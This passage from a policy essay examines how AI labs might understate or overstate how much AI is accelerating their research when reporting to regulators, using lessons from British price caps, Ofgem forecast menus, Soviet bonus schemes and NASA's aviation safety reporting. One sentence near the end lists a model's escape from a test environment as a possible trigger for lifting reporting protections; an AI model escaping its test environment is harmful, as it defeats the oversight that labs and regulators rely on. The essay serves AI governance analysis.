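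Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, replied to METR on X that many of its conclusions matched his own and that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check, but he considered the missing details commercially sensitive and thought rivals could use them to speed up. His reply supports both uncertainty and secrecy as explanations, but it doesn't directly explain why the two versions of the August report differed.

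### Reasons to report a higher figure

Anthropic also had strong reasons to look fast. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as a business plan built on "closing the loop", in which AI builds better AI, and on the claim that Anthropic will otherwise lose to its rivals. An investor who accepts that plan would take a higher acceleration factor as a sign that it is working. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the filing also warns that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The phrase "may imminently meet" could therefore serve both as a warning about risk and as good news for investors.

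Anthropic published its eightfold code figure in June, days after filing to go public. Tom's Hardware pointed out that nobody had audited it or the other figures released with it. One of those came from a test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The result is impressive, but it concerns one task and gives little idea of how fast the company as a whole is progressing.

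A company might exaggerate its speed for political reasons too. Fortune reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of using safety fears to win regulation that would slow its rivals, and that Anthropic denies this. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide slowdown, and his first concern was that AI was doing a growing share of the work of building its successors. A high acceleration factor supports that argument, whether or not Amodei has a commercial motive for making it.

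If these motives had dominated in August, Anthropic could have rounded 1.97 up to two and announced that it had reached its threshold, but it chose the lower description. That is some evidence against exaggeration in the Risk Report, but much weaker evidence about figures the company writes for other readers. A lab can give recruits an impressive measure of personal productivity and safety reviewers a cautious measure of overall progress without contradicting itself.

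People can also easily overstate their own productivity in good faith. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research counts a gain as fourfold if Anthropic would be equally happy to lose all AI help and have technical staff who could do any kind of work four times as fast. Redwood Research thought Anthropic's models were very unlikely to be worth that much. By October, staff were putting their gain at about twelvefold, but they did so through emoji reactions to informal Slack polls, and METR treated the answers as very loose evidence.

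METR (2026) published a more careful survey in May and found that the reported gain depended heavily on what respondents were asked to estimate. They said AI tools had made them about three times as fast, but had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. The two can differ because people use AI for extra tasks that weren't worth doing before. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027.

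Respondents were broadly consistent, and METR removed only 3% of them for anomalous answers. But consistent answers can all be too high, and METR saw tentative reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains, including lower answers from its own staff. A company could quote the threefold gain in speed from a survey like this to impress recruits, or the 1.4-fold gain in value if it was worried about a threshold.

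## Obligations fixed in advance by price caps, menus and long-term contracts

A regulator's commitment weakens the ratchet only if it promises to delay, weaken or drop the link between reports and obligations. If the regulator instead publishes the rule that turns reports into obligations and follows it every year, the incentive to understate remains, as the tractor arithmetic showed.

British regulators have made promises of delay to telephone, energy and water companies since the 1980s.

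### Price caps and the years after a review

In 1982 the British government was preparing to privatise British Telecom (BT) and asked the economist Stephen Littlechild to compare ways of controlling its prices. Littlechild (2024), in *Incentive Regulation from the Inside*, recalls that officials favoured limits on the company's rate of return. Under such limits, a company that cuts its costs soon has to cut its prices too, so it gains little. Littlechild proposed a cap under which prices could rise each year by inflation minus a fixed number, X, and BT would keep whatever it saved while the cap lasted. The government eventually set X at 3%, so if retail prices rose by 5%, BT's could rise by 2%.

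Reckon's *Longer-term price controls* (2009), a consultancy's paper for the energy regulator Ofgem, treats a five-year price cap as Ofgem's commitment not to fully compensate a company for higher costs, or take away the full benefit of lower ones, during that period. Ofgem then reviews the company's spending needs and sets new terms. Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations Overview Document* (2025) sets the current terms for gas and electricity transmission and gas distribution, which run from April 2026 to March 2031.

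Regulatory lag is economists' term for the delay between a change in costs and the matching change in prices. William Baumol argued in 1968 that this lag benefits society. Linhart, Radner and Sinden (1991) explain in *A Sequential Mechanism for Direct Price Regulation* that the lag preserves the incentive to improve productivity, which approaches zero as reviews become continuous. An AI regulator that revised a lab's obligations after every quarterly filing would be fairly close to that limit.

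A fixed term is weakest in its last few years. Suppose a company can make a permanent saving, but customers will receive all of it from the next review onward. The table shows how much of the saving's value the company keeps at a discount rate of 10%.

| Year in which the saving starts | Years until the review | Share kept under a fixed cap | Share kept under a rolling scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 38% | 38% |
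| 2 | 4 | 32% | 38% |
| 3 | 3 | 25% | 38% |
| 4 | 2 | 17% | 38% |
| 5 | 1 | 9% | 38% |

A company that identifies the saving in year five does better to delay it until after the review. It then keeps 38% of the saving instead of 9%, and the new cap is based on its old, higher costs. Reckon warns that companies may similarly delay investment if the next review could bring extra revenue for it.

A rolling scheme removes a company's reason to delay savings by letting it keep each saving for five years from the day it starts. If a saving begins in year four, the company keeps it for the last two years of the current cap and the first three of the next. The regulator has to work out when each saving began. A company could fake a saving by overspending the year before, unless the scheme charges it for overspending in the same way.

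### How well the promises held

The longer the terms last, the more outdated they can become. CEPA's *Review of the RIIO framework and RIIO-1 performance* (2018), a consultancy's report for Ofgem, gives an example from gas distribution. The safety regulator gave the networks more discretion over replacing old iron pipes, but Ofgem had based their allowances on the previous, more expensive approach and had not built in any way to revisit them.

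Large profits under a fixed cap can also make the cap politically hard to sustain. The government set the first five-year caps for the 12 electricity distribution companies in England and Wales, and Littlechild, by then the electricity regulator, had to reset them in 1993–95. The press thought he should already have intervened to remove what it saw as excess profits. He let the caps run, then proposed unprecedented price cuts, which the press thought too small. Many newspapers called for his resignation, and he eventually reopened his review and tightened the new caps. Littlechild writes that, in retrospect, he was trying to run incentive regulation while the media demanded rate-of-return regulation.

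An AI regulator would probably face worse pressure to break a promise, since more than customers' bills would be at stake.

One option in Reckon's paper is meant to make a long-term commitment easier to keep. A ten-year price control would include a review after five years, but the review could change the company's revenue only if the company's duties had changed. An AI regulator could similarly promise to revisit obligations when a new kind of danger appeared, but not because a lab had reported faster progress.

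A regulator could also set a company's price cap independently of its own results. Littlechild suggested a single X for all ten regional water authorities, so that each would in effect compete with the others. The government instead gave each its own figure, letting prices rise by 3% to 7% a year above inflation at first, and Littlechild now thinks he underestimated how hard it would be to impose a uniform X on such different companies. Linhart and colleagues propose prices that fall at a preset rate. Their regulator never asks about costs, so the company has nothing to misreport. But the regulator must choose the rate well, and if the company runs out of cash, its manager loses the job and ordinary regulation returns for a while.

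The AI equivalent would be obligations that tighten on a set timetable, whatever the labs report. If progress sped up unexpectedly, the obligations would tighten too slowly just when tighter ones were needed.

### Delay and partial links in the lab model

In the model of one lab's report, a slightly higher figure costs the lab $c\lambda/(r+\lambda)$ in later obligations, or 0.83 with the standard numbers. This is the deterrent to honest reporting. Suppose the regulator promises to wait $d$ extra years before a report takes effect and then to let through only a share $s$ of its effect. The understatement becomes

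$$\theta - m = \frac{1}{k}\left[\frac{s}{(1+r)^d}\cdot\frac{c\lambda}{r+\lambda} - v\right]$$

At a discount rate of 10%, a further five-year delay reduces the deterrent to 62% of its value. The table compares a published report, which gives the lab a benefit of $v$ = 0.3 from investors and recruits, with a confidential one, which gives it no benefit.

| Promise | Deterrent left | Understatement if published | Understatement if confidential |
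|---|---|---|---|
| To follow a published formula | 100% | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| To wait five extra years | 62% | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| To let through half the effect | 50% | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| To do both | 31% | −0.02 | 0.13 |
| To drop the link | 0% | −0.15 | 0 |

Cutting the revision weight λ from 0.5 to 0.25 would still leave 86% of the deterrent, because the cut mainly spreads the same burden over more years.

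Removing the link between a lab's report and its obligations doesn't make the public figure accurate, because the lab still gains from appearing to automate research quickly. In this model, the report is exactly right only if it has no effect on obligations and no audience to impress, or if the incentive to understate automation happens to cancel the incentive to overstate it.

An impatient lab responds much more to delay. At a discount rate of 50%, five extra years of delay reduce the deterrent to about 13% of its original size, and a lab that published its figure would overstate it by 0.12. An end date strengthens the effect. If ARI's nine-year plan included such a delay, a report from year four would not take effect until year ten, so no report after year three would burden the lab unless Congress renewed the regime.

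The delay is a serious drawback in a fast-moving field. A lab working at twice its old pace would make ten years of ordinary progress during the five extra years.

Fixing obligations for five years and then reviewing them would also recreate the timing problem of price caps. A lab that saw a jump in automation in year five might find a reporting method that moved it into the next year's report, just after the review, so a regulator should be suspicious of a surge in that year. If each report took effect a fixed number of years after filing, as in a rolling scheme, the lab would gain nothing special by moving the jump past a review date.

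### The Soviet bonus for an honest target

Delay reduces the penalty for honesty. A regulator can also reward accuracy directly, as the Soviet reform of 1971 was meant to do by letting managers name their own targets. Weitzman describes the scheme as having three steps.

1. Planners assign a tentative target $\bar{y}$ and a bonus $\bar{B}$ for meeting it.
2. The manager names a target $\hat{y}$. The planned bonus rises by β for each unit above the tentative target and falls by β for each unit below it.
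3. The factory produces $y$. The manager earns α for each unit above the named target or loses γ for each unit below it.

The final bonus is

$$B = \bar{B} + \beta(\hat{y}-\bar{y}) + \begin{cases}\alpha(y-\hat{y}) & \text{if } y \ge \hat{y}\\ -\gamma(\hat{y}-y) & \text{if } y < \hat{y}\end{cases}$$

and honesty pays when

$$0 < \alpha < \beta < \gamma$$

Soviet guidelines set α at least 30% below β and γ at least 30% above β. Suppose α is 70 roubles per tractor, β is 100 and γ is 130. Suppose also that the tentative target is 1,000 tractors with a bonus of 50,000 roubles, and the manager knows the factory will make 1,200.

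| Target the manager names | Planned bonus | Adjustment after production | Final bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50,000 | +14,000 | 64,000 |
| 1,100 | 60,000 | +7,000 | 67,000 |
| 1,200 | 70,000 | 0 | 70,000 |
| 1,300 | 80,000 | −13,000 | 67,000 |

A manager earns 100 roubles for each tractor promised and delivered, but only 70 for each tractor delivered without a promise. For a tractor promised but not delivered, the manager gains 100 roubles and then loses 130. Promising too few or too many tractors therefore leaves the manager 30 roubles worse off, per tractor, than an accurate promise would.

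If the manager is unsure of output, naming one more tractor gains β − α when the factory reaches the higher target and loses γ − β when it doesn't. The best target balances the two, so that

$$P(y \ge \hat{y}) = \frac{\gamma-\beta}{\gamma-\alpha}$$

With these rates the probability is one half, so the manager names the median forecast. If γ were 190, the manager would name a target that the factory had a 75% chance of reaching. Planners could therefore choose how cautious a forecast they wanted by setting the rates.

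All this assumes that the tentative target doesn't depend on what the manager says or does. Suppose instead that planners raise next year's tentative target by half of any excess, as in the earlier tractor example. If they measure the excess by the target the manager named, naming one tractor fewer costs 30 roubles now and saves later bonuses worth 83 roubles today, so the manager will understate. If they measure it by actual output, the manager still names an honest target but plans to make fewer tractors, because each extra one is again worth only a sixth of its bonus.

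The reform was meant to delay this. Planners were supposed to fix the numbers for all five years of a plan at the start, so Weitzman expected only a milder ratchet. But the instructions vaguely allowed targets to be changed in extraordinary situations, and the authorities had sometimes adjusted earlier schemes to even out bonuses between factories. Freixas and colleagues confirmed that factories under the new scheme may still hide what they can do when planners can't commit in advance.

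Bengt Holmström found that, for a planner who can commit, revising targets generally works better than leaving them fixed, despite the ratchet effect. A regulator that could keep its commitments might therefore do better with a weak link between past reports and later obligations than with no link.

### Ofgem's version for spending forecasts

Ofgem introduced a similar scheme, the Information Quality Incentive, in 2004. According to Oxera's *Menu regulation* (2018), it was the first British use of menu regulation, in which a company picks from several combinations of reward and risk, and its choice reveals what it expects.

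A network company that expects to spend £100 million has a reason to forecast £130 million, since a higher forecast may bring a higher allowance and the company keeps part of anything it doesn't spend. *British Gas Trading Limited*, a 2015 appeal decision by the Competition and Markets Authority, explains how Ofgem tried to counter this. Ofgem set the allowance by giving its own estimate of efficient costs a weight of 75% and the company's forecast 25%. A higher forecast also reduced the company's upfront payment and the share of any underspend it could keep.

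The table shows the result, in millions of pounds, for a company that spends £100 million when Ofgem's estimate is also £100 million.

| Forecast | Allowance | Share of underspend kept | Gain or loss against allowance | Upfront payment | Total (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 97.5 | 65% | −1.6 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 60% | 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 110 | 102.5 | 55% | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
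| 120 | 105 | 50% | 2.5 | −1.8 | 0.7 |
| 130 | 107.5 | 45% | 3.4 | −3.9 | −0.6 |

An honest forecast earns a company the most, but sometimes only slightly more than an inflated one. Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018) gives an example under the gas distribution terms. A company that spent £85 million would earn £12.4 million if it had forecast £85 million and £12.1 million if it had forecast £105 million. It could easily recover the £0.3 million difference if the higher forecast raised Ofgem's own estimate even slightly.

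By 2018, companies expected to spend systematically less than they had forecast. Some of the difference may have been real savings, but Ofgem thought some companies might have inflated their forecasts, so it reconsidered the scheme. One alternative, borrowed from the water regulator, gave a company a larger share of savings if it forecast lower costs. This was meant to encourage honest forecasts, but a ratchet effect could discourage them. Ofgem asked whether companies would really submit demanding forecasts if the regulator might use them to set lower allowances.

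The current rules have a similar aim. The chapter "Truth Telling and Efficiency Incentives" in Ofgem's *RIIO 3 SSMD Overview* (2024) covers a reward scheme for business plans and a scheme for sharing savings. According to Oxera (2025), the sharing factor from 2026 is 39% in gas transmission and 50% in gas distribution.

### A menu for labs' forecasts

A regulator could ask each lab to forecast its own acceleration factor for the coming year and charge it for errors. Honest forecasts require only that α < β < γ, so the regulator could drop the Soviet requirement that α be positive. A positive α rewards the manager for making extra tractors, and an AI regulator presumably doesn't want to pay labs to speed up.

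Suppose β is zero and a lab pays $3 million for every 0.1 by which its measured factor exceeds the forecast and $1 million for every 0.1 by which it falls short. Under the formula above, the lab should forecast a figure that its measured factor has a 25% chance of exceeding. If it thinks any value between 1.8 and 2.6 is equally likely, it forecasts 2.4. The penalties are deliberately set to push the forecast high, because an unexpected surge is more dangerous than an unexpected shortfall.

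The scheme fails if the forecast also sets the lab's obligations. Suppose every 0.1 in the forecast adds $1 million to that year's obligations. The lab would do best to name 2.2, its median estimate. If every 0.1 added more than $3 million, the lab would name the lowest figure the rules allowed, because the saving would exceed the fee for being wrong. The regulator would have to raise the fees or promise to base obligations on something else.

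Someone other than the lab would also have to measure the result, using a method fixed before the year began. Otherwise a lab that had forecast 1.6 could choose a baseline and an index that made the result 1.6.

### Changes that both sides want

A long-term contract could bind the regulator more firmly than a policy statement, because a court can enforce it. But a court will usually not intervene if both parties agree to change the terms. In the example of the two labs, the regulator promised to hold every lab's obligations at $6 million. Once a lab has shown itself to be slow, the regulator thinks $2 million would be enough, so both are better off if they agree to cut the lab's obligations. But a fast lab that expects such deals will report that it is slow, and the promise will no longer prevent misreporting.

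Ofgem once changed its terms in electricity distributors' favour after seeing their plans. It had said that a company that matched Ofgem's estimate of efficient costs would earn no extra reward. After the distributors filed, Ofgem cut its estimates so far that no company still in the scheme would have earned an upfront reward, and it moved the break-even point to 2.9% above the estimate. This cost consumers about £290 million, though Ofgem argued that its tougher cost estimates saved them more. The change didn't alter which forecast earned a company the most, but the CMA noted that unexpected changes of this kind can affect the credibility of a regulator's later commitments.

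British Gas Trading, an energy supplier that paid to use the networks, challenged the change. The CMA accepted that some adjustment was reasonable but partly upheld the complaint. Its decision cut the companies' revenue by around £105 million, according to Oxera's *Electricity distribution*. The appeal was the first by a network user against an Ofgem price control. Giving rival labs or public-interest groups a similar right to appeal could make it harder for an AI regulator and a lab to agree privately on lighter obligations.

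When long-term contracts are impossible, shorter relationships may be better. Auray, Mariotti and Moizeau (2007), in *Dynamic Regulation of Quality*, study companies that maintain a lasting asset, such as a road network. A company that has good luck this year expects quality to be higher next year, and therefore its own profits to be lower. This creates a ratchet even though each year's luck is independent of the last, and without commitment the public gains from shorter franchises. But a government can put road maintenance out to tender again more easily than it can transfer a lab's models and staff to another company.

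Strict standards are another way to resist renegotiation. *Consumer Standards as a Strategic Device to Mitigate Ratchet Effects* examines how much weight legislators should tell a regulator to give to a firm's profits. Suppose a service is worth £100 million a year to consumers. An efficient firm can provide it for £40 million and an inefficient one for £80 million. If the firm is probably efficient, a regulator that could commit would offer £40 million in each of two years and go without the service if the firm refused.

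Without commitment, if only inefficient firms refused in year one, the regulator would offer £80 million in year two, since the service is worth more than that. An efficient firm would then refuse as well and make £40 million in year two.

How readily the regulator offers the higher price depends on its mandate. If it values £1 of profit half as much as £1 for consumers, it offers that price whenever it thinks the chance that the firm is efficient is below one half. If it gives profits no weight, it does so only when the chance is below one third. An efficient firm then gains less by refusing, but some inefficient firms go without work that would have been worth doing. The paper finds that a strict mandate is worthwhile when efficient firms are fairly common, and that a more lenient one doesn't help.

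Most frontier labs are probably fast, which seems to favour a strict safety agency, but strictness could also make honesty more costly for an AI lab. It can't in the paper's model, where a firm that reveals its efficiency loses all its later profit under either mandate. The strict agency in the earlier example raised only a slow lab's obligations, by $3 million. If it also raised a fast lab's obligations by that amount, passing for slow would again save the full $8 million.

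## Limits on how reports may be used and what they cost

A legislature can let officials collect reports but forbid them to use the reports in certain ways. The United States has done this for aviation safety since the 1970s and for official statistics since at least 2002.

### Pilots who would not report to their regulator

In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed in northern Virginia, killing 92 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, then asked pilots and others to report incidents that had nearly become accidents. Linda Connell, director of the system that replaced this programme, told General Aviation News (2012) that it received no reports. Pilots didn't report their mistakes because the FAA could take away their licences.

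The pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive the information, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The union suggested NASA, which already studied human error in aviation and had no power over licences. NASA took over in April 1976. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, writes that the volume of reports then rose about tenfold.

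The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the program's current rules. NASA staff delete anything that could identify the people involved and return the name strip to the reporter without keeping a copy, but they pass reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached. The FAA will not ask NASA for any other reports, and a federal regulation bars it from using them, or anything derived from them, in enforcement.

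The FAA can still act if it learns of a violation from someone else. It may record the violation, but it will not fine or suspend a pilot who reported the incident to NASA within 10 days, provided the violation was inadvertent, did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and was the pilot's first in five years. This waiver gives pilots a positive reason to report that confidentiality alone would not provide.

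In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, tried to end the waiver, which then protected everyone involved in an incident if any one of them reported it. Bond said it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots over two years, while the FAA completed 324. One airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. A congressman replied that more than a quarter of the blocked cases failed because the FAA hadn't asked NASA about a report within the 45 days allowed. Under the compromise that followed, the waiver covers only the person who files.

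An earlier FAA scheme offers some of the best evidence that protection matters. From 1968 the agency collected reports of near misses and promised immunity. After it withdrew the promise about a year later, reports fell sharply, and it abandoned the scheme in 1971. Who collects the reports probably matters too, since the programme that failed in 1975 also seems to have offered a waiver.

According to *CALLBACK*, the system's newsletter, NASA now receives more than 10,000 reports a month, and the FAA knows of no breach of confidentiality while NASA has run the system. This shows that pilots trust the system, but not what share of incidents they report or how many accidents the reports have prevented. Confidentiality also prevents follow-up, because once NASA has returned the identification strip, nobody can call the pilot with another question.

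The FAA does use what it learns to change procedures. One night, a controller at Las Vegas directed a pilot to fly at 3,500 feet where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800. The report of this incident was the second of its kind, so NASA alerted the FAA, which changed its procedures there. Other reports could lead to stricter rules for every pilot. Eisenbraun thought this prospect, more than fear of self-incrimination, kept some people from taking part.

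The aviation system therefore removes the penalty for reporting, but reports can still ratchet up the rules that apply to everyone. This matters little to most pilots, since one report among thousands rarely changes a rule, but it would matter much more to one of five AI labs.

An independent collector also helps when the regulator itself wants a low number. After most US air traffic controllers lost their jobs in a 1981 strike, the FAA often cited a fall in reported near collisions as a sign that flying was still safe. According to *Aviation Safety* (Moore, 1987), a report for Congress, a consumer group obtained the raw reports and found many missing from the FAA's database. Some had never reached headquarters. The FAA raised its count for 1983 from 286 to 475 and its count for 1984 from 299 to 589, which meant that reports had risen 24% between the two years rather than 5%. An AI regulator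 that had assured Congress its rules were working might also be slow to count an alarming filing.

### Figures that the government may not use against a firm

A federal statistical law in the U.S. Code's *Public Printing and Documents* (2022) gives broader protection to data that an agency collects under a pledge of confidentiality and only for statistics. The agency's staff can see the data, as can contractors and researchers who agree in writing to follow the rules. None of them may use it for regulation, law enforcement or anything else that affects the rights or benefits of a particular identifiable firm. An official who wilfully discloses the data commits a felony punishable by up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both.

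The agency can still send a respondent's answers to prosecutors if the respondent lied. Similar rules would be useful for AI labs because the government could not use an honest report of fast progress against the lab that filed it, but could punish a false one.

There is less evidence that the law works than there is for aviation. Congress passed the law because it found that declining trust in confidentiality pledges makes statistics less accurate and complete, but that finding does not measure the law's effect.

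The law also allows officials to describe groups and to base policy on the results. If the figures showed that AI labs as a group were speeding up, a regulator could tighten the rules for all of them without breaking the pledge.

Labs are hard to keep anonymous when there are so few of them. The law treats data as identifiable if someone could reasonably infer whose it is, even indirectly. Suppose a statistical office publishes an average acceleration factor of 1.6 for five labs, and four of them have already announced factors of 1.4. Anyone can work out that the fifth lab's factor is 2.4. The office might therefore have to withhold the average when it is most interesting.

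### Choosing to know less

A regulator can sometimes gain by making it harder for itself to get information. *Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer 1995) shows that when information about an agent's performance is easier to get, the agent's incentives can weaken, because it is harder for the principal to carry out its threats. Suppose an official threatens to suspend any lab that has a serious security failure. If the official can easily discover that a failure was bad luck and the lab is otherwise careful, lifting the suspension will seem sensible. Because labs expect this, they take less care.

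*Arm's length relationships without moral hazard* (Crémer, 2009) is more relevant to reporting. It shows that cutting the flow of information between a principal and an agent can strengthen the agent's incentive to reveal what it knows.

In the example of fast and slow labs, a fast lab that passed for slow saved $8 million, worth $7.2 million today. Suppose instead that an independent office collects reports from five labs and tells the regulator only how many are fast, and the regulator sets every lab's obligations at the average. A fast lab that falsely reports being slow then lowers the average by a fifth of $8 million, or $1.6 million, which is worth $1.44 million to it today.

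With 100 labs the saving would be only $72,000, which is another reason pooling reports suits pilots better than AI labs. The five labs could also act together. If all were fast and all reported being slow, each would save the full $7.2 million. They wouldn't need a secret agreement, since an industry group could recommend a cautious way of measuring acceleration.

The regulator also pays for its ignorance. It can't direct extra safeguards to the fast lab because it doesn't know which one that is.

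Governments sometimes split powers between agencies for a similar reason. *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) attributes the existence of multiple regulators to the government's limited ability to commit. In the paper's basic model, however, two regulators produce a less efficient outcome than one.

OpenAI proposed a partial split for AI in June 2026. The government's testing office, CAISI, would evaluate the most capable models before release and receive labs' measurements of how far AI was speeding up its own development. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the lab could release the model anyway. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, argues that CAISI's inability to block a release makes the evaluation close to advisory.

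A lab would have less to fear from an evaluator with so little power. But CAISI would also use its findings to advise policymakers on whether to add safeguards, so a high measurement could still increase the lab's obligations later.

### What ARI's promise leaves open

Under ARI's blueprint, the regulator would never penalise a developer for a truthful disclosure alone, but an honest report of faster progress could still lead to several burdens for the developer.

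| Possible consequence | Who bears it | Does the promise prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| A fine for the high figure | The lab that reported | Yes |
| More demanding reporting | The lab that reported | No |
| A closer examination | The lab that reported | No |
| A penalty for ignoring its own safety framework | The lab that reported | No, because the penalty is for the failure |
| Stricter standards in the next cycle | Every covered lab | No |

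The promise therefore doesn't prevent a ratchet. The model of one lab's report included no fine for honest reporting, and the lab still understated its factor by 0.42 in a confidential filing because of later obligations.

How much the lab would understate under ARI's plan depends on how the regulator used the filings. If the regulator used them only to set a common standard based on the average of five labs' reports, the lab's report would have a fifth of its former effect on its own obligations, and the understatement would fall from 0.42 to 0.08. If the lab could also defend any figure within 0.4 of the truth, it would still understate by 0.48.

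A safety regulator might prefer to base the standard on the fastest lab, since that lab may pose the greatest danger. The fastest lab would then have nearly the full incentive to understate, at least until its report matched the second-fastest lab's. If the two fastest labs reported 2.4 and 2.0, the first could lower the standard to 2.0 by itself, but no further.

ARI would also protect a developer that finds and corrects its own filing errors in good faith. This gives an honest lab less reason to leave a mistake uncorrected, though a correction upwards could still bring new obligations. The protection needs a time limit, as in aviation. Without one, a lab could wait until it heard that auditors were coming and then claim to have just found its error. No fine would then be large enough to deter false reports, whereas $28.8 million was enough to deter a fast lab in the earlier example, where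 auditors caught one false report in four. ARI's good-faith condition should exclude a lab that waits in this way, but good faith is hard to disprove when a defensible method produced the low figure.

The regulator would publish an annual report combining the labs' data. This would keep each lab's figures from competitors and the public, but not from the regulator, which would receive every filing separately. ARI would let Congress divide the regulator's functions among several agencies, so lawmakers could give the filings to an independent office, though the blueprint doesn't require this.

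The nine-year sunset limits how long any new obligation can last. Suppose a high report adds $1 million a year to a lab's costs until the regime ends. At a 10% discount rate, the present value of those added costs is $5.3 million if the lab files at the end of year one, but only $0.9 million if it files at the end of year eight. Without an end date, it would be $10 million in either year.

However, Congress would decide whether to renew the regime after official reviews of how well it had worked. Reporting rapid acceleration in year eight could make renewal more likely. If the regime cost a lab $20 million a year, raising the chance of a nine-year renewal by 10 percentage points would add $18 million to the lab's expected costs, before discounting. The sunset might therefore make labs more honest in the middle years but less honest just before the vote.

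### The price of waiting

A promise not to act on reports does little harm when the reported figures change slowly. In the model of one lab's report, waiting five extra years to act reduced the understatement in the confidential filing to the regulator by 0.16, from 0.42 to 0.26. But if the true factor rose by just 0.04 a year, the obligations would fall another 0.20 behind it over those five years.

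If a lab's pace doubled within a year, its acceleration factor would rise from 1 to 2, and a two-month delay would cancel the gain in accuracy. A regulator would then do better to act at once on a figure that was somewhat too low. This assumes that low reports still follow the true trend. If every lab reported the same figure whatever its speed, acting quickly on the reports would achieve nothing.

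Ordinary rule-making already causes some delay. Khan points out that a US agency revising binding requirements must invite public comment and give a reasoned basis for each change. An AI regulator might find it hard to justify a new standard in public if its main evidence was one lab's confidential filing. This difficulty would protect the lab a little, but it would also slow the response to a real danger.

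ARI proposes an emergency power that would let senior officials order a lab to stop developing or using a model. The order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

Even a rarely used power of this kind could make labs less candid. Suppose a halt would cost a lab $500 million, and filing honestly raises the chance of a halt by one percentage point. Honest filing then costs the lab $5 million on average, more than two thirds of the $7.2 million that a fast lab saved by hiding in the earlier example. If the court's demand for evidence cut the added risk to a tenth of a percentage point, the average cost would fall to $0.5 million.

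### Exceptions, audited triggers and obligations that can fall

The aviation system keeps its exceptions narrow by tying them to events. A pilot knows that the protection usually covers an ordinary mistake but not an accident or a crime. For AI, the exceptions could be the theft of a model, a model's escape from a test environment, or severe harm that an examiner foresaw. A high acceleration factor by itself would not remove the protection.

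Such events are hard to define. Khan notes that in 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting critical cyber incidents, and that four years later it was still not settled which incidents companies had to report. A vague exception would again leave labs uncertain.

The government could also promise to act only on evidence from other sources, as the FAA does. Under ARI's plan, the government would have several other sources, including examiners, incident reports and whistleblowers. But the FAA also excludes evidence derived from a protected report, whereas ARI would let a worrying filing prompt an examination. Applying the FAA's rule to AI would be risky because a filing might be the only early sign of a serious danger.

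A better compromise is probably to let audited computing records trigger new obligations, but not labs' own estimates. A lab would then have no regulatory reason to lower its best estimate, although it could still reorganise its work to change what the records show.

The trigger should include the amount of computing power that AI uses autonomously as well as its share of the lab's total. If the share doubles from 30% to 60% while the total triples, the amount grows sixfold. A trigger based only on the share would also let a lab offset a rise in automation by buying more computing power for other work.

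Computing records may not show a speedup that comes from better ideas or better models. Chan and colleagues argue that their metrics are most useful together, since each can make up for the others' weaknesses. If a lab's protected estimate tripled while its computing records barely changed, the regulator would know that its trigger was missing something. It could improve the trigger for every lab at the next review, though this would bring back a weak form of the ratchet.

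Letting obligations fall as well as rise removes much of the incentive to hide a temporary surge, but it creates an incentive to exaggerate a decline. Suppose past reports have set a lab's obligations at the level for a factor of 2.2, and its true factor has since dropped to 1.6. If obligations can never fall, the lab gains nothing by reporting 1.3 instead of 1.6, but if they can, the lower report brings lighter obligations.

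The regulator could deal with this by lowering obligations only when audited records support it. A lab that had slowed down would then have good reason to show auditors its records. ARI's rule that safety margins must never fall could still apply to dangers that don't depend on the pace of research, such as model theft. Measures added because of a surge could expire unless audited records still justified them.

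These devices suit different purposes, and one filing can't serve all of them equally well.

| Purpose | Suitable arrangement | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Learning how fast AI research is speeding up | An independent office collects labs' best estimates under statistical confidentiality and can prosecute lies | Nobody can act on one lab's estimate |
| Setting standards for all labs | The regulator uses audited computing records, and standards can rise or fall | Records measure automation better than pace |
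| Finding mistakes and near misses | Labs that report a lapse promptly avoid a fine, except for serious harm or deliberate violations | Some careless labs escape punishment |
| Stopping an imminent danger | Officials can use any evidence to order a short halt, which a court then reviews | Labs become somewhat less candid |

A government could use all four at once if it kept labs' best estimates out of the second and third. The hardest choice is whether the independent office may warn emergency officials about a single lab. If progress could double within a year, the office should probably have that power, even though labs would then give slightly less candid estimates. The law could limit this effect by requiring the office to name the danger it feared and by allowing officials to use the warning only for the emergency.
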